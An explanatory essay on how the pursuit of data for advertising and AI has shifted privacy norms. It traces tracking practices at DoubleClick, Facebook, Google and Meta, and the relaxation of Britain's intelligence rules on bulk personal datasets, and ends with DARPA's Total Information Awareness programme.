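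### Keeping data and keeping up with rivals

Because data is non-rival, a company can also keep it for purposes that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose that storing a customer's record for a year costs 1 cent, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a new product will make the record worth 1 euro. The expected gain is 2 cents, so the company keeps it. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that hackers will steal the record and cost the customer 5 euros, the expected harm is 5 cents. Deleting the record would then be better overall, but the company will not do so unless it has to pay for the harm. AI strengthens the motive to keep data, because developers have already found valuable uses for text and pictures that people posted for other reasons.

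Old data may be worth less than managers hope, however. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) predicts that data loses value more or less steadily with age. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Chiou and Tucker, who found little evidence that keeping logs for longer made search engines much more accurate. They also cite work on Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data, so four times the history only doubled the improvement. Even if old data adds little to a known use, it could still prove valuable in a new one, and a manager who deletes it gives up that chance.

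Companies also collect more data because they fear losing business to rivals. Suppose that two advertising companies each earn 50 million euros a year, and that either can spend 5 million on tracking people more closely. If only one does so, it takes 10 million of the other's revenue and ends up with 55 million, while the other is left with 40 million. If both do so, each ends up with 45 million. Each company is therefore better off with closer tracking, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, they have more capable systems and no more customers, and the public has less privacy.

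Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026) tried to measure the gap between private and public gains across an economy. They calibrated a model to data on American firms and estimated that advances in data processing raised productivity by 3.8 to 4.4 per cent over two decades. They put the welfare gain at only 0.3 to 1.4 per cent, partly because firms produced too much information. These estimates depend heavily on the model, because nobody can observe the same economy without the advances.

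*On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a market of users, platforms and a company that buys data from the platforms. When the buyer values the data highly, all the platforms in the model offer their services to users. If AI developers become willing to pay more for data, more free services may become worth running for the data alone.

### Experiments with real people

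In an online experiment, the economists Friehe, Gerhards and Weber asked participants how much money they would accept for personal information when selling it could expose another participant to a personalised price. According to King's Business School's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), participants asked for about 60 cents more when the expected cost to the other person was 2 euros. On average, they therefore took into account less than a third of the harm to others.

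The participants treated certain harm and a 50 per cent chance of harm alike, which suggests they were following a moral rule rather than calculating. *Keep them out of It!* (2025) also reports that participants who learned what a peer had decided became, on average, more willing to sell. One person's sharing can therefore encourage another's by example as well as by lowering the price. Prompts to think about social norms made people 10 to 12.5 per cent less willing to sell.

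*Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked more than 6,300 American Amazon users for their purchase histories. Payment made people more likely to share. The researchers then asked those who had refused whether they would agree for a larger, hypothetical sum, and 330 people, or 5.22 per cent of all participants, said they would not share for any amount. If they meant it, they are the people Acemoglu and colleagues expect to lose most, because the other shoppers would sell at some price and reveal part of what this group wants to hide.

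People may also hold back less with data than with money. Rockenbach, Sadrieh and Schielke (2021), in *Paying with your personal data*, asked participants to contribute to a common pool that benefited the contributors. In some versions, the pool also brought large profits to a "big player" who contributed nothing. The big player's presence made participants less willing to give neutral tokens but not private information, so resentment of its profits did not limit data collection in this experiment.

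## How did online advertising change what people accept?

Online advertising is the oldest large case of companies gathering data about people to better predict their behaviour. The industry has collected browsing records since the 1990s, long enough to compare what companies first promised with what they do now.

### How a system chooses an advertisement

When someone opens a web page with space for an advertisement, an automated auction decides within a fraction of a second what to show. Many advertisers pay only if the person clicks, so the platform running the auction multiplies each bid by the probability that this person will click and shows the advertisement with the highest result. For advertisers who want sales, it predicts the probability of a purchase instead. Google and Meta also adjust the result for the quality of the advertisement.

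Suppose an insurer bids 4 euros per click and a shoe shop bids 1 euro. Of 1,000 readers of a news site, 0.2 per cent would click on the insurance advertisement and 0.5 per cent on the shoe advertisement. The insurance advertisement would earn more, so the platform shows it to everyone. The platform then learns that 100 of the readers looked at running shoes on other sites this week. Those 100 click on shoe advertisements 3.2 per cent of the time, and the other 900 do so 0.2 per cent of the time.

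| Readers | Expected revenue from insurance | Expected revenue from shoes | Advertisement shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, without browsing records | €8.00 | €5.00 | Insurance |
| The 100 who looked at shoes | €0.80 | €3.20 | Shoes |
| The other 900 | €7.20 | €1.80 | Insurance |

With the browsing records, the platform expects to earn €10.40 instead of €8.00, and readers click five times instead of twice. The platform could not have learned who wanted shoes from what readers did on the news site. Advertising companies therefore pay or persuade other sites to carry their code. When a page containing the code loads, the reader's browser contacts the advertising company, which recognises the browser by a cookie it stored there earlier. The code can also report that the person later bought something. Without such reports, the platform would not know which of its purchase predictions were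 right and could not easily improve them.

In the table, advertisers pay their full bids, but in many auctions the winner pays only what it needs to beat the runner-up. Under that rule, if the insurer and the shoe shop were the only bidders, better data would reduce the platform's revenue from €5.00 to €2.60, because nobody else would compete hard for the shoe shoppers. Levin and Milgrom (2010) discuss this problem in *Online Advertising*. The problem goes away if a second insurer and a second shoe shop join the auction, so detailed data is worth most to a platform with many advertisers, such as Google or Meta.

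Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, made the best-known general argument about this business in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff argues that Google and its imitators sell predictions of what people will do, and that competition forces them to keep improving those predictions, a pressure Zuboff calls the prediction imperative. In this account, companies first collect more kinds of data, from more parts of life and about more intimate matters. Eventually they try to influence behaviour, because steering people towards an action is the surest way to predict it.

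Zuboff also describes how the public gets used to this. A company takes data without asking until it meets resistance. People grow accustomed to the practice while lawsuits and inquiries drag on. The company then makes limited concessions and pursues the same aim in a form that is easier to defend. Researchers can check this sequence against the history of particular practices.

### From anonymous browsing to named accounts

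DoubleClick, the largest online advertising network of the late 1990s, used cookies to track browsers across the sites that carried its advertisements. Its early privacy policy promised that it did not collect names, addresses or other details that would identify a person. In 1999 DoubleClick bought Abacus Direct, which held the catalogue purchases of nearly 90 million American households under their names and addresses, and planned to link those records to its browsing data.

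In February 2000 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about DoubleClick's plan to merge names with anonymous browsing records. The FTC opened an inquiry, several states began their own, and DoubleClick's share price fell. In March its chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, said it had been a mistake to plan this before the government and industry had agreed on privacy standards, and DoubleClick shelved the plan. The FTC closed its inquiry in 2001 without finding that the company had broken its privacy policy.

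The standards came in July 2000, when a group of advertising networks agreed on a code with the FTC's support. Under the code, a network needed a person's opt-in consent before attaching a name to browsing records it already held. For records it collected in future, it only had to give clear notice and a chance to opt out. The code thus permitted, on conditions, the practice that one company had planned before a backlash stopped it.

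Google bought DoubleClick in 2008. Pamela Jones Harbour, the only FTC commissioner to vote against allowing the purchase, warned about what Google could do with the two companies' combined data. Google later promised in its privacy policy not to combine DoubleClick's cookie data with information that identified a person, unless that person opted in.

In June 2016 Google removed the promise and changed its policy so that it could associate people's activity on other sites and apps with their personal information, depending on their account settings. Google asked existing users to agree to the change and switched the setting on by default for new accounts. The change attracted little notice until October, when the news organisation ProPublica reported it. Google replied that it had changed its system because people now used several devices, and that existing users had a choice.

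Australia's competition regulator sued in 2020, arguing that Google had misled users about the change. The Federal Court dismissed the case in 2022, finding that Google had obtained account holders' informed consent. Legally, then, Google had kept its old promise to existing users. But the default for new users still reversed what the industry had accepted after the DoubleClick affair, and every year more of Google's users had joined under it. DoubleClick's plan to link names to browsing had wiped out much of its market value in 2000. Journalists took four months to notice when Google, a larger company, did the same in 2016.

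### Beacon and the code that replaced it

Facebook launched Beacon in November 2007 with 44 partner sites. When a Facebook user bought a cinema ticket or a piece of furniture from a partner, the site reported the purchase to Facebook, which could announce it to the user's friends. A small notice let the user decline, and Facebook treated ignoring it as consent. One user, Sean Lane, bought a diamond ring as a surprise for his wife, and she learned of it from Facebook.

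The campaign group MoveOn collected more than 50,000 signatures against Beacon. Within a month Facebook had made it opt-in, Zuckerberg had apologised, and users could switch it off entirely. A security researcher found that partner sites kept sending data to Facebook about people who had declined the announcement or logged out. Lane and others sued in 2008. Facebook agreed the next year to close Beacon and pay 9.5 million dollars, most of which went to a new privacy foundation and to lawyers.

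Facebook soon began receiving data from shops again by another route. In 2010 it offered other sites its Like button, which contacted Facebook whenever a page containing it loaded, whether or not the visitor clicked. The company said at first that it did not use this information to target advertisements, but in June 2014 it announced that it would use people's activity on other sites and apps to do so, with an opt-out. Its current tool, the Meta Pixel, lets a shop report what a visitor looked at, put in the basket and bought.

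The Pixel sends Facebook much the same information as Beacon did, from far more sites. The main difference is that friends no longer see it. Many of Beacon's critics probably objected more to the publicity than to the collection. Nissenbaum's theory explains why, since a customer who shares a purchase with a shop does not expect colleagues to see it. The collection was also inappropriate by that standard, but few people could object to what they could not see. Beacon's closure changed what users saw, and is therefore poor evidence that protest changes how much a company collects.

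### Fingerprints and chats

Users can delete cookies, and several browsers now block those set by advertising companies. Fingerprinting gets around this by combining details that a device reveals in ordinary use, such as its screen size, fonts, language and operating system, into a pattern that few other devices share. In 2019 Google's Chrome team wrote that users cannot clear a fingerprint, and that the technique "subverts user choice and is wrong". Google's rules barred companies using its advertising products from identifying people this way.

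Google announced in December 2024 that it would drop the ban from 16 February 2025. It cited new techniques for protecting privacy and the growth of internet-connected televisions, on which cookies don't work well. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, called the change irresponsible and reminded businesses that they would still have to meet legal consent requirements. Google went ahead on the announced date.

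The reversal changed what Google's customers may do, and does not prove that Google itself fingerprints people. It is still strong evidence of a change in norms, because Google had condemned fingerprinting on principle five years earlier and the practice had not become any easier for users to control. The industry, however, was losing other ways of recognising people, including on iPhones, where apps must now ask permission to track.

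Most recently, Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that from 16 December it would use what people typed or said to its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see advertisements for hiking boots. The company said it would not base advertisements on chats about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or politics. Users could adjust their general advertising preferences, but could opt out of this use only by avoiding the chatbot. Meta left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at launch. European regulators and courts had repeatedly rejected Meta's legal grounds for personalised advertising, including legitimate interest.

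Privacy and consumer groups asked the FTC to intervene, but Meta introduced the change on schedule. Open Terms Archive is a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Its *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that Facebook also expanded its collection of data on people's activity outside Meta's products, including their in-person use of other companies' services. At the same time, Facebook removed details from its policy about which information determines the ads a person sees.

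Unlike clicks, the chats contain people's plans and worries, described at length. Meta already had them on its servers, so the change required no new collection. The relevant protection would have been a purpose limitation rule, but the United States has no general one. Unlike in the DoubleClick and Beacon cases, Meta faced no pressure strong enough to make it delay.

### What tracking data is worth

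The prediction imperative assumes that tracking makes advertising much more effective. Several economists have tried to measure by how much.

Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, used surveys from 9,596 online campaigns that asked 3.3 million people how likely they were to buy the advertised product. People had been randomly assigned to see the advertisement or not, so comparing their answers gave a measure of each campaign's effect. Goldfarb and Tucker then compared countries before and after European governments brought in privacy rules that restricted tracking. In the affected countries, banner advertisements became about 65 per cent less effective at changing people's stated intention to buy, compared with elsewhere. The loss was greatest on general sites such as news pages, whose content reveals little about what a reader wants, whereas a site about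 cruises can advertise cruises without knowing anything else about its visitors.

People don't always buy what they tell a survey they intend to buy. Something besides the law may also have changed in Europe during those years. To check for this, Goldfarb and Tucker looked at Europeans who visited sites outside Europe. Advertisements on those sites had not become less effective for them, which makes the law a more likely cause than a change in European tastes.

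In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) studied the prices of advertisements shown to people who had opted out of behavioural targeting through AdChoices, a programme run by the American advertising industry. On the exchange they studied, these advertisements earned 52 per cent less than those shown to comparable people who had not opted out. The economists estimated the loss at about $8.58 a year for each person who opted out. Only 0.23 per cent of American advertisements went to such people, so the industry lost very little from the programme.

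That figure counts only the people who found, understood and used the programme, so it doesn't prove that people accept tracking, though it is sometimes cited that way. A large share of iPhone users have refused tracking when an app asked them directly.

A third study, *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019), found a much smaller effect. Using transactions from one large American media company, it estimated that a publisher earned only about 4 per cent more for an advertisement when the reader's cookie was available. Google reported the same year that turning off other companies' cookies for a random group of users reduced revenue by 52 per cent on average at 500 large publishers. The two studies used different methods and covered different sites, and Google had an interest in showing that cookies mattered.

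A careful experiment can still overstate what society would lose by restricting tracking. If one reader in 400 hides their browsing, a shoe shop can reach all the runners it needs among the other 399 and will offer very little to advertise to the hidden one. If every reader hides it, the shop must bid for readers without knowing who runs, or stop advertising, and prices for untracked readers would probably recover somewhat. The studies by Johnson and colleagues and by Google compare tracked and untracked people in a market where most people are tracked, so they measure what a single company loses by limiting tracking while its rivals continue.

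The largest experiment, reported in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022), covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. These advertisers normally asked Meta to find people likely to buy, which requires reports of purchases from the advertisers' own sites. For a small random share of users, Meta instead delivered the same campaigns to people likely to click, which it can learn from its own pages. The researchers also withheld the advertisements from some users so they could count the customers who would not have bought without them.

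The median cost of winning one such customer was 43.88 dollars with the data from other sites and would have been 60.19 dollars without it, an increase of 37 per cent. Losing the data hurt small advertisers most, and using it also brought in more customers who were still buying six months later. Meta employed one of the researchers, which is a reason for some caution, although such a test can only be run on a company's own systems.

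These results support the first part of Zuboff's argument. Data on behaviour elsewhere makes an advertising system considerably better at its task, and the benefit is clearer than that of giving more text to a language model already trained on trillions of words. The results are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because none of the studies tested whether each additional, more intimate kind of data is worth collecting. A record of yesterday's shoe shopping may provide most of the gain, and a person's conversations may add little. Meta has published no comparable experiment on chats.

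### Meta's terms for businesses

In October 2026 Meta tried to extend to other businesses a permission it had first obtained from advertisers. Its advertising terms already let it crawl advertisers' websites, meaning visit and copy the pages automatically. One obvious use is checking where an advertisement leads. Its commercial terms, which apply to any business use of its products, had no such clause. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) reports that the new version would have added one covering every company that ran a Facebook page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel, even if it had never bought an advertisement. There was no opt-out, so a company that objected would have had to stop using Meta's products for business.

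The clause authorised Meta to collect content from any site associated with the business and to create "test credentials" to access pages. Meta could use the content to develop, improve, research and train its products. Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, first reported the clause on 15 October after asking three legal experts to review the text. They concluded that Meta could use the clause to argue that it had permission to copy news sites and train AI on them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said the wording could also let Meta pose as a user to get past a registration page.

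Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the update was "not about scraping news sites" and that Meta wanted accurate information about products for sale when it recommended advertisements and posts. The company told Nieman Lab that it was only combining clauses from several documents, and that it would still respect robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may copy. The new text didn't mention robots.txt, however, and a contract grants what its words allow, even if Meta's account was sincere. Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, suggested another motive in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (2026). American courts have disagreed about whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, and a signed permission would protect Meta if the courts ruled against it.

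Meta retreated in stages, which Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, sets out for Nieman Lab:

- On 16 October it removed the word "train" and limited the use of the content to "advertising and business products".
- On 23 October it moved the starting date from 30 October to 20 November.
- On 28 October it promised to consult publishers first.
- On 5 November it took down the new terms and paused them indefinitely.

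Removing the word "train" made less difference than it seemed to. News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), written on behalf of more than 2,000 American publishers, pointed out that Meta could still use their content to "develop" and "improve" products, and had not defined which products counted as advertising and business products. Developers improve AI products largely by training them, so the narrower wording still left room for training. Meta did concede something by limiting the use to business products, but those could include the AI agents it sells to businesses.

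Pressure from courts and regulators probably mattered more than the argument over words. On 28 October a Norwegian court suspended Meta's new business terms at the request of 180 media companies, according to *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. A Brazilian court also issued an injunction. On 30 October Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position, but it had not yet decided whether Meta had broken the law (CMA, 2026).

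Publishers had advantages that people using a chatbot lack. They could read a contract closely, had trade associations and lawyers, and could show a court that they had something to sell. According to the same report, Meta can already train its models on the public posts of ordinary Facebook and Instagram users, and no comparable coalition has stopped it. The publishers were mainly defending their right to be paid for their work, although their sites also hold personal information, including readers' comments.

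The pause also left in place the older advertising terms, which let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). Meta announced a three-stage consultation on 18 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026), a Japanese news report. Meta plans to show publishers and regulators a revised draft in early 2027 and has not set a new start date for the terms.

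## Why did Britain relax its rules on bulk datasets held by intelligence agencies?

In 2023, Britain's intelligence agencies asked for lighter rules on some of the datasets they hold, arguing in part that the existing rules were slowing their work on AI. Unlike most companies that want more data, they had to justify their request to an outsider.

Three British intelligence agencies hold bulk personal datasets, such as passport details, travel records and telephone directories. MI5 deals with threats inside Britain, MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications and defends computer networks. The practice is much older than AI. During the First World War, one government department kept a card index of ships, sailors and traders to follow transatlantic shipping. The public learned of the modern datasets only in March 2015, when the Intelligence and Security Committee, a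 group of parliamentarians who oversee the agencies, revealed them and criticised the lack of legal restrictions.

### The 2016 rules

Parliament responded with Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, most of which took effect in 2018. Part 7 applies once an agency wants to keep and analyse a dataset, and doesn't limit which datasets the agency may acquire. To keep and analyse one, the agency needs a warrant issued by a senior minister and approved by a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who reviews the use of surveillance powers. Both must consider the warrant necessary, for example to protect national security, and proportionate to its aim. Officials call this the double lock.

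A class warrant covers a type of dataset, so an agency can add another dataset of that type fairly quickly. A specific warrant covers a single dataset, and an agency needs one if the data includes health records or private information. The agency has to check the contents of each dataset, often by hand, to find out which warrant it needs.

Part 7 made no exception for public data. An agency needed a warrant to analyse an online encyclopaedia, because the encyclopaedia contains information about many people of no interest to the agency. A company or a police force could download and use the same encyclopaedia under ordinary data protection law.

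### What the agencies asked for

The government asked David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, to examine the agencies' request, and published his findings as the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). The agencies told Anderson that training a machine learning model takes a large amount of data similar to the data it will be used on, and that the best data is usually public. Such data often contains incidental personal information. MI5, for example, trains models to spot firearms in photographs, and a collection of such photographs becomes a bulk personal dataset if it shows enough people's faces. GCHQ had used bulk datasets to build a model that searches other material for key words in English and a foreign language at once, so analysts can sort documents in languages they don't read.

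When agency staff train a model this way, they use the patterns in the whole dataset and do not look up individuals. This is a fair reason to treat training as less intrusive than searching, although a trained model can retain passages of its training text, as Google found with earlier versions of Gemma.

Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 took a median of more than three months to get a new class or specific warrant after identifying the data. AI developers try different datasets to see which gives the best model. A team that waited three months for each new dataset, and tried them one after another, could try four in a year. Its commercial partners could try the same four in a week, since Part 7 did not apply to them.

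The rule on checking contents was even harder to follow for the web text commonly used to train language models, because nobody can read billions of pages to see whether they contain private information. The agencies also said they were losing data scientists, or failing to recruit them, partly because these specialists could not understand why it took months to get a warrant for standard open-source training data.

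Many of the agencies' complaints were about sharing, acquiring and storing data, not about AI. Without their own warrant, intelligence officers working overseas beside Ministry of Defence staff could not receive a dataset the ministry had lawfully acquired, even at a terminal in the same room. Organisations that supplied data disliked having to apply special safeguards, and asking them to do so could reveal that an intelligence agency was the customer. Commercial storage products did not meet Part 7's requirements, so agencies had to adapt them or build their own.

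Anderson found the most striking examples of harm at MI6, where delays had affected operations. The review team questioned the staff involved and confirmed many of the examples. But the details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm any particular delay caused.

The agencies described the double lock as reasonably efficient. Most of the burden came from the checks before a warrant application and the storage and record-keeping rules afterwards. The agencies also caused some of the delay themselves, since MI5 expected to halve the time by simplifying its internal procedures. This evidence supports cutting paperwork more than it supports removing the minister or the judge.

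### The objections and Anderson's answer

The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International opposed any weakening of the rules. They told Anderson that the existing safeguards were minimal and "wholly inadequate to provide even a basic protection of rights". Liberty objected to bulk powers in principle. Privacy International argued that no technological change since 2016 had prevented Part 7 from working as Parliament intended.

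The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the Act, disagreed. It argued that the amount of data had grown, that cheap commercial tools could analyse it, and that people could now trace most data about human activity back to real individuals. This last change brought more datasets under Part 7. The Home Office treated that as a reason for lighter rules, but it could equally be a reason for strict ones, because a dataset reveals more about people once someone can trace it back to them.

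Anderson acknowledged the argument that more sophisticated analysis called for tighter regulation, but supported the change. The change would affect only the small minority of datasets that intruded least on privacy, and the agencies would still need authorisation that other users of the same data did not. Because of delays, the agencies had missed opportunities. Anderson also thought that the main danger to Britain was shifting from terrorism to rivalry with hostile states, which made speed more valuable.

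Anderson also compared the British rules with those of allies. The US Department of Defense gives its intelligence organisations wide freedom to use public information, Canada applies lighter controls to publicly available datasets, and an Australian review had rejected legislation on bulk datasets altogether. Britain was unusually strict by comparison, though that doesn't mean the others had struck a better balance.

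Company practice was also a benchmark. Anderson asked in 2015 why public authorities, under proper supervision, should not do what was already widespread in the private sector, and the agencies' complaints about their commercial partners relied on the same comparison. If company practice is the standard, then the more routinely AI developers copy a dataset from the web, the more excessive a warrant requirement for the same dataset can look. A change in what companies do can therefore loosen the rules for the state, even if nobody decided that the companies' practice was right.

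The agencies originally proposed to approve the low-privacy datasets themselves, through a senior manager outside the applicant's line of management. Anderson would not support this because an agency always has an interest in classing data as low-privacy. He made judicial approval a condition of his support. A minister would authorise classes of low-privacy data and a judge would approve them. The agency could then add datasets to a class by notifying a judge, but it would need a judge's approval for any dataset outside the classes.

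### The low-privacy test

Parliament created the new regime, Part 7A, in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, which took effect on 14 October 2024. It covers datasets whose nature means that the people in them "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Anyone applying this test must consider all the circumstances, particularly five factors, each of which the government illustrated in its code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025).

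| Factor | The government's example of data that might qualify |
|---|---|
| The nature of the data | A public telephone directory |
| How far the people made it public or agreed to its publication | Answers to a survey whose participants knew the results would appear |
| How far an editor, or someone following professional standards, controlled its publication | A collection of news articles |
| How widely people know about it | Data disclosed and discussed in legal proceedings |
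| How far others have already used it in public | A dataset that industry or universities use widely in data science |

These factors can conflict. Suppose hackers steal a dating site's records and post them on an obscure website. Anyone who finds the records can use them, but the people they describe did not publish them or agree to their publication, no editor checked them, and few people know they exist. Anderson used a similar example to argue that meeting a single factor should not be enough. Under the UK government code, meeting one factor is also not enough by itself, but a dataset can qualify even when none of the five applies. This leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies the test. Under the last factor, earlier use by others can also reduce the protection a dataset receives.

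Parliament did not adopt all of Anderson's scheme. The table compares it with the original rules and the new ones.

| | Part 7 in 2016 | Anderson's proposal | Part 7A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises a group of datasets | A minister | A minister | The head of the agency or an official acting for them |
| Who approves that decision | A judge | A judge | A judge |
| What the judge reviews | Necessity and proportionality | Whether the data is low-privacy | Whether the data is low-privacy |
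| How long the authorisation lasts | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Anderson wanted a minister to authorise the groups partly so that a politician would be accountable for them. Under Part 7A, ministers approve the arrangements for storing the data and receive a yearly report on it, but don't decide which data belongs in the regime. The agency decides whether keeping a dataset is necessary and proportionate, and the judge reviews only whether it passes the low-privacy test.

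An agency no longer has to search a very large dataset exhaustively for private information. If an analyst later comes across some, the agency must stop using that part and either delete it or seek an ordinary warrant. The rule is sensible for billions of web pages, but it protects only people whose information an analyst happens to notice.

Part 7A also relies on the agencies to store data safely, and their record is mixed. MI5 has had repeated problems with its ageing computer systems. In October 2026 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the agencies, disclosed that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other portable devices (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). Some may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO did not allege that any had reached an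 adversary. It had first raised the underlying problem several years earlier, so Part 7A did not cause it.

### Training models as a reason for lighter rules

Anderson's team considered whether using data to train models might justify lighter oversight, but the agencies did not argue strongly for this and the review made no recommendation on it. The government later took up the idea in its draft code of October 2024, also called *Bulk Personal Datasets*. The code stated that how data is used could affect people's reasonable expectation of privacy, and gave building and testing machine learning models as an example. Data that would not routinely count as low-privacy could therefore qualify if the agency used it only to develop capabilities.

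Suppose an agency holds a million recordings of people speaking on local radio phone-ins, some of them about illness or debt. An official might decide that the callers still have some expectation of privacy, and that the agency needs an ordinary warrant to search the recordings for a particular person. Under the code, the same official could decide that the recordings are low-privacy if the agency will use them only to train a speech-recognition system.

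The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, discussed this passage with the government at length. In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), he agreed that the intended use was relevant, but did not accept that training a model pointed to a low expectation of privacy. Depending on the model's purpose, "it might actually suggest the contrary". The callers might well mind more if the system was meant to identify people by their voices. The government still kept the passage in the final code, published in June 2025.

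The Act also lets an agency define a whole category of data by its use, and the code gives "research and capability development" as an example. Once a judge has approved a category, the agency can add datasets to it without returning to the judge, though an official must still decide that each one passes the test. The agency needs separate authorisation to use the data for anything else. Leveson wrote that an agency would have to satisfy a judge that such a category had appropriate limits. IPCO had already raised concerns about how the agencies defined their categories after seeing draft applications shortly before the regime began.

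Of all the changes, the one in this passage is the clearest evidence that the pursuit of AI capability changed a rule. The agencies' other problems could have led Parliament to create a lighter regime for news articles and encyclopaedias even if nobody had been training models, but they do not explain why a dataset should need less protection because its purpose is to train a model.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, argues that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and that governments still exempt them from many rules. In an accompanying report, Privacy International concludes that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps in the regulation of AI. Because of the secrecy, it can say only that the agencies are "likely" to be using AI for tasks such as profiling and translation.

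### Other changes in the same Act

Parliament loosened other rules in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI. It extended ordinary warrants for bulk datasets from six months to twelve. The Home Office had asked for the change, arguing that the value of a dataset changes slowly, so a minister can judge it better after a year. Anderson had asked how often ministers or judges refused to renew a warrant and learned that they never had.

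The Act also covered communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and how, but not what they said. It is an offence for a public authority to obtain this data from a phone or internet company without lawful authority. The Act now makes clear that a company's voluntary disclosure counts as lawful authority, and a new code on communications data took effect on 6 June 2025. IPCO welcomed the clarification because the old wording had caused practical difficulties. The police and other law enforcement bodies, which mostly use the data to investigate crime, accounted for about 96 per cent of the authorisations to obtain it in 2024, so their ordinary casework is enough to explain this change.

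In one respect the Act made the rules stricter. Part 7 had never applied when an agency consulted a dataset held by someone else, and IPCO told the government about this gap after reviewing the practice in 2019. Since 2025, a new Part 7B has required the agencies to get a warrant for this, with the full double lock. IPCO expects to have difficulty checking how the agencies use Part 7B, because an agency will not want to leave a dataset's owner with a record of whom it searched for.

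### How much data the change affects

MI5 and MI6 estimated for Anderson that about 20 per cent of their bulk datasets would qualify as low-privacy, while GCHQ estimated closer to 8 per cent of its own. Anderson warned that the share could rise well above these figures if the new route proved much easier. The estimates are a baseline for checking whether the loosening stays as small as Anderson expected.

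The share of datasets classed as low-privacy could rise with or without a loss of protection for existing data. For example, an agency with 100 datasets, 20 of them low-privacy, would raise the share to 50 per cent by adding 60 public datasets for training models. The data it already had would be as well protected as before. The share would also reach 50 per cent if the agency instead moved 30 existing datasets into the new regime, but the people in those datasets would lose the stronger protection they had.

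The published figures cannot yet distinguish between these cases. IPCO counts the warrants and renewals under the original Part 7:

| Year | Class warrants | Specific warrants |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 101 | 85 |
| 2020 | 108 | 76 |
| 2021 | 111 | 66 |
| 2022 | 111 | 77 |
| 2023 | 114 | 83 |
| 2024 | 89 or 98 | 69 |

IPCO's report gives two totals for class warrants in 2024. The lower one is more likely to be right because it matches the report's statement that judges considered 90 applications and refused one. Both totals show a fall in 2024, but Part 7A can explain little of it because it applied for only the last eleven weeks of the year. The totals will probably keep falling because warrants now last twelve months, so the agencies will renew them half as often. Even if the rules had stayed the same, the totals would not show the share of low-privacy data, because a class warrant can cover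 any number of datasets.

The report has no count of authorisations under Part 7A. The Act requires the head of each agency to report to a minister every year on the datasets held under the new regime, and the minister to report to the Intelligence and Security Committee. But the minister's report need only cover the categories of dataset, and an agency can add many datasets to a category without changing the number of categories.

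## What do American and Chinese security agencies show?

Twenty years before Britain's agencies asked for lighter rules to help them train models, an American defence research agency set out to build a system that would have needed far more data about ordinary people.

### Total Information Awareness

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened an Information Awareness Office in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, directed it. The office's central project, Total Information Awareness, was a prototype meant to combine tools from other research projects to find terrorists before they attacked.

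Poindexter (2002), in *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, compared finding terrorists to finding submarines in an ocean of noise. People who plan an attack have to buy things, travel and communicate, and each of these transactions leaves a record. Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools* (2002) says the relevant transactions might include credit card purchases and the issuing of pilot's licences or science degrees. According to MIT Technology Review's *Total Information Overload*, the research assumed that some of the most useful data might lie outside government databases, and that the government was not using it because of legal or policy restrictions. The office had therefore concluded that a more capable system would need data that existing rules put off limits.

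Such a system needs so much data because a pattern in one type of record can flag far more innocent people than terrorists. Suppose that 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million people, and that a pattern in travel bookings flags 99 per cent of the terrorists but also 1 per cent of everyone else. The system would then flag 990 terrorists and about 3 million other people. It could reduce the false alarms by flagging only people who also look suspicious in other types of record.

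| Types of record that must all look suspicious | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 3,000,000 |
| 2 | 980 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 970 | 300 |

The system is useless with one type of record but looks excellent with three, so a designer who believed the table would want everyone's bank, travel and phone records. But the table is right only if errors in different records are unrelated, and they usually are not. An aid worker who often flies to a war zone probably also sends money and phones people there. The 99 per cent figure is also too high, because too few attacks had taken place for anyone to learn a reliable pattern.

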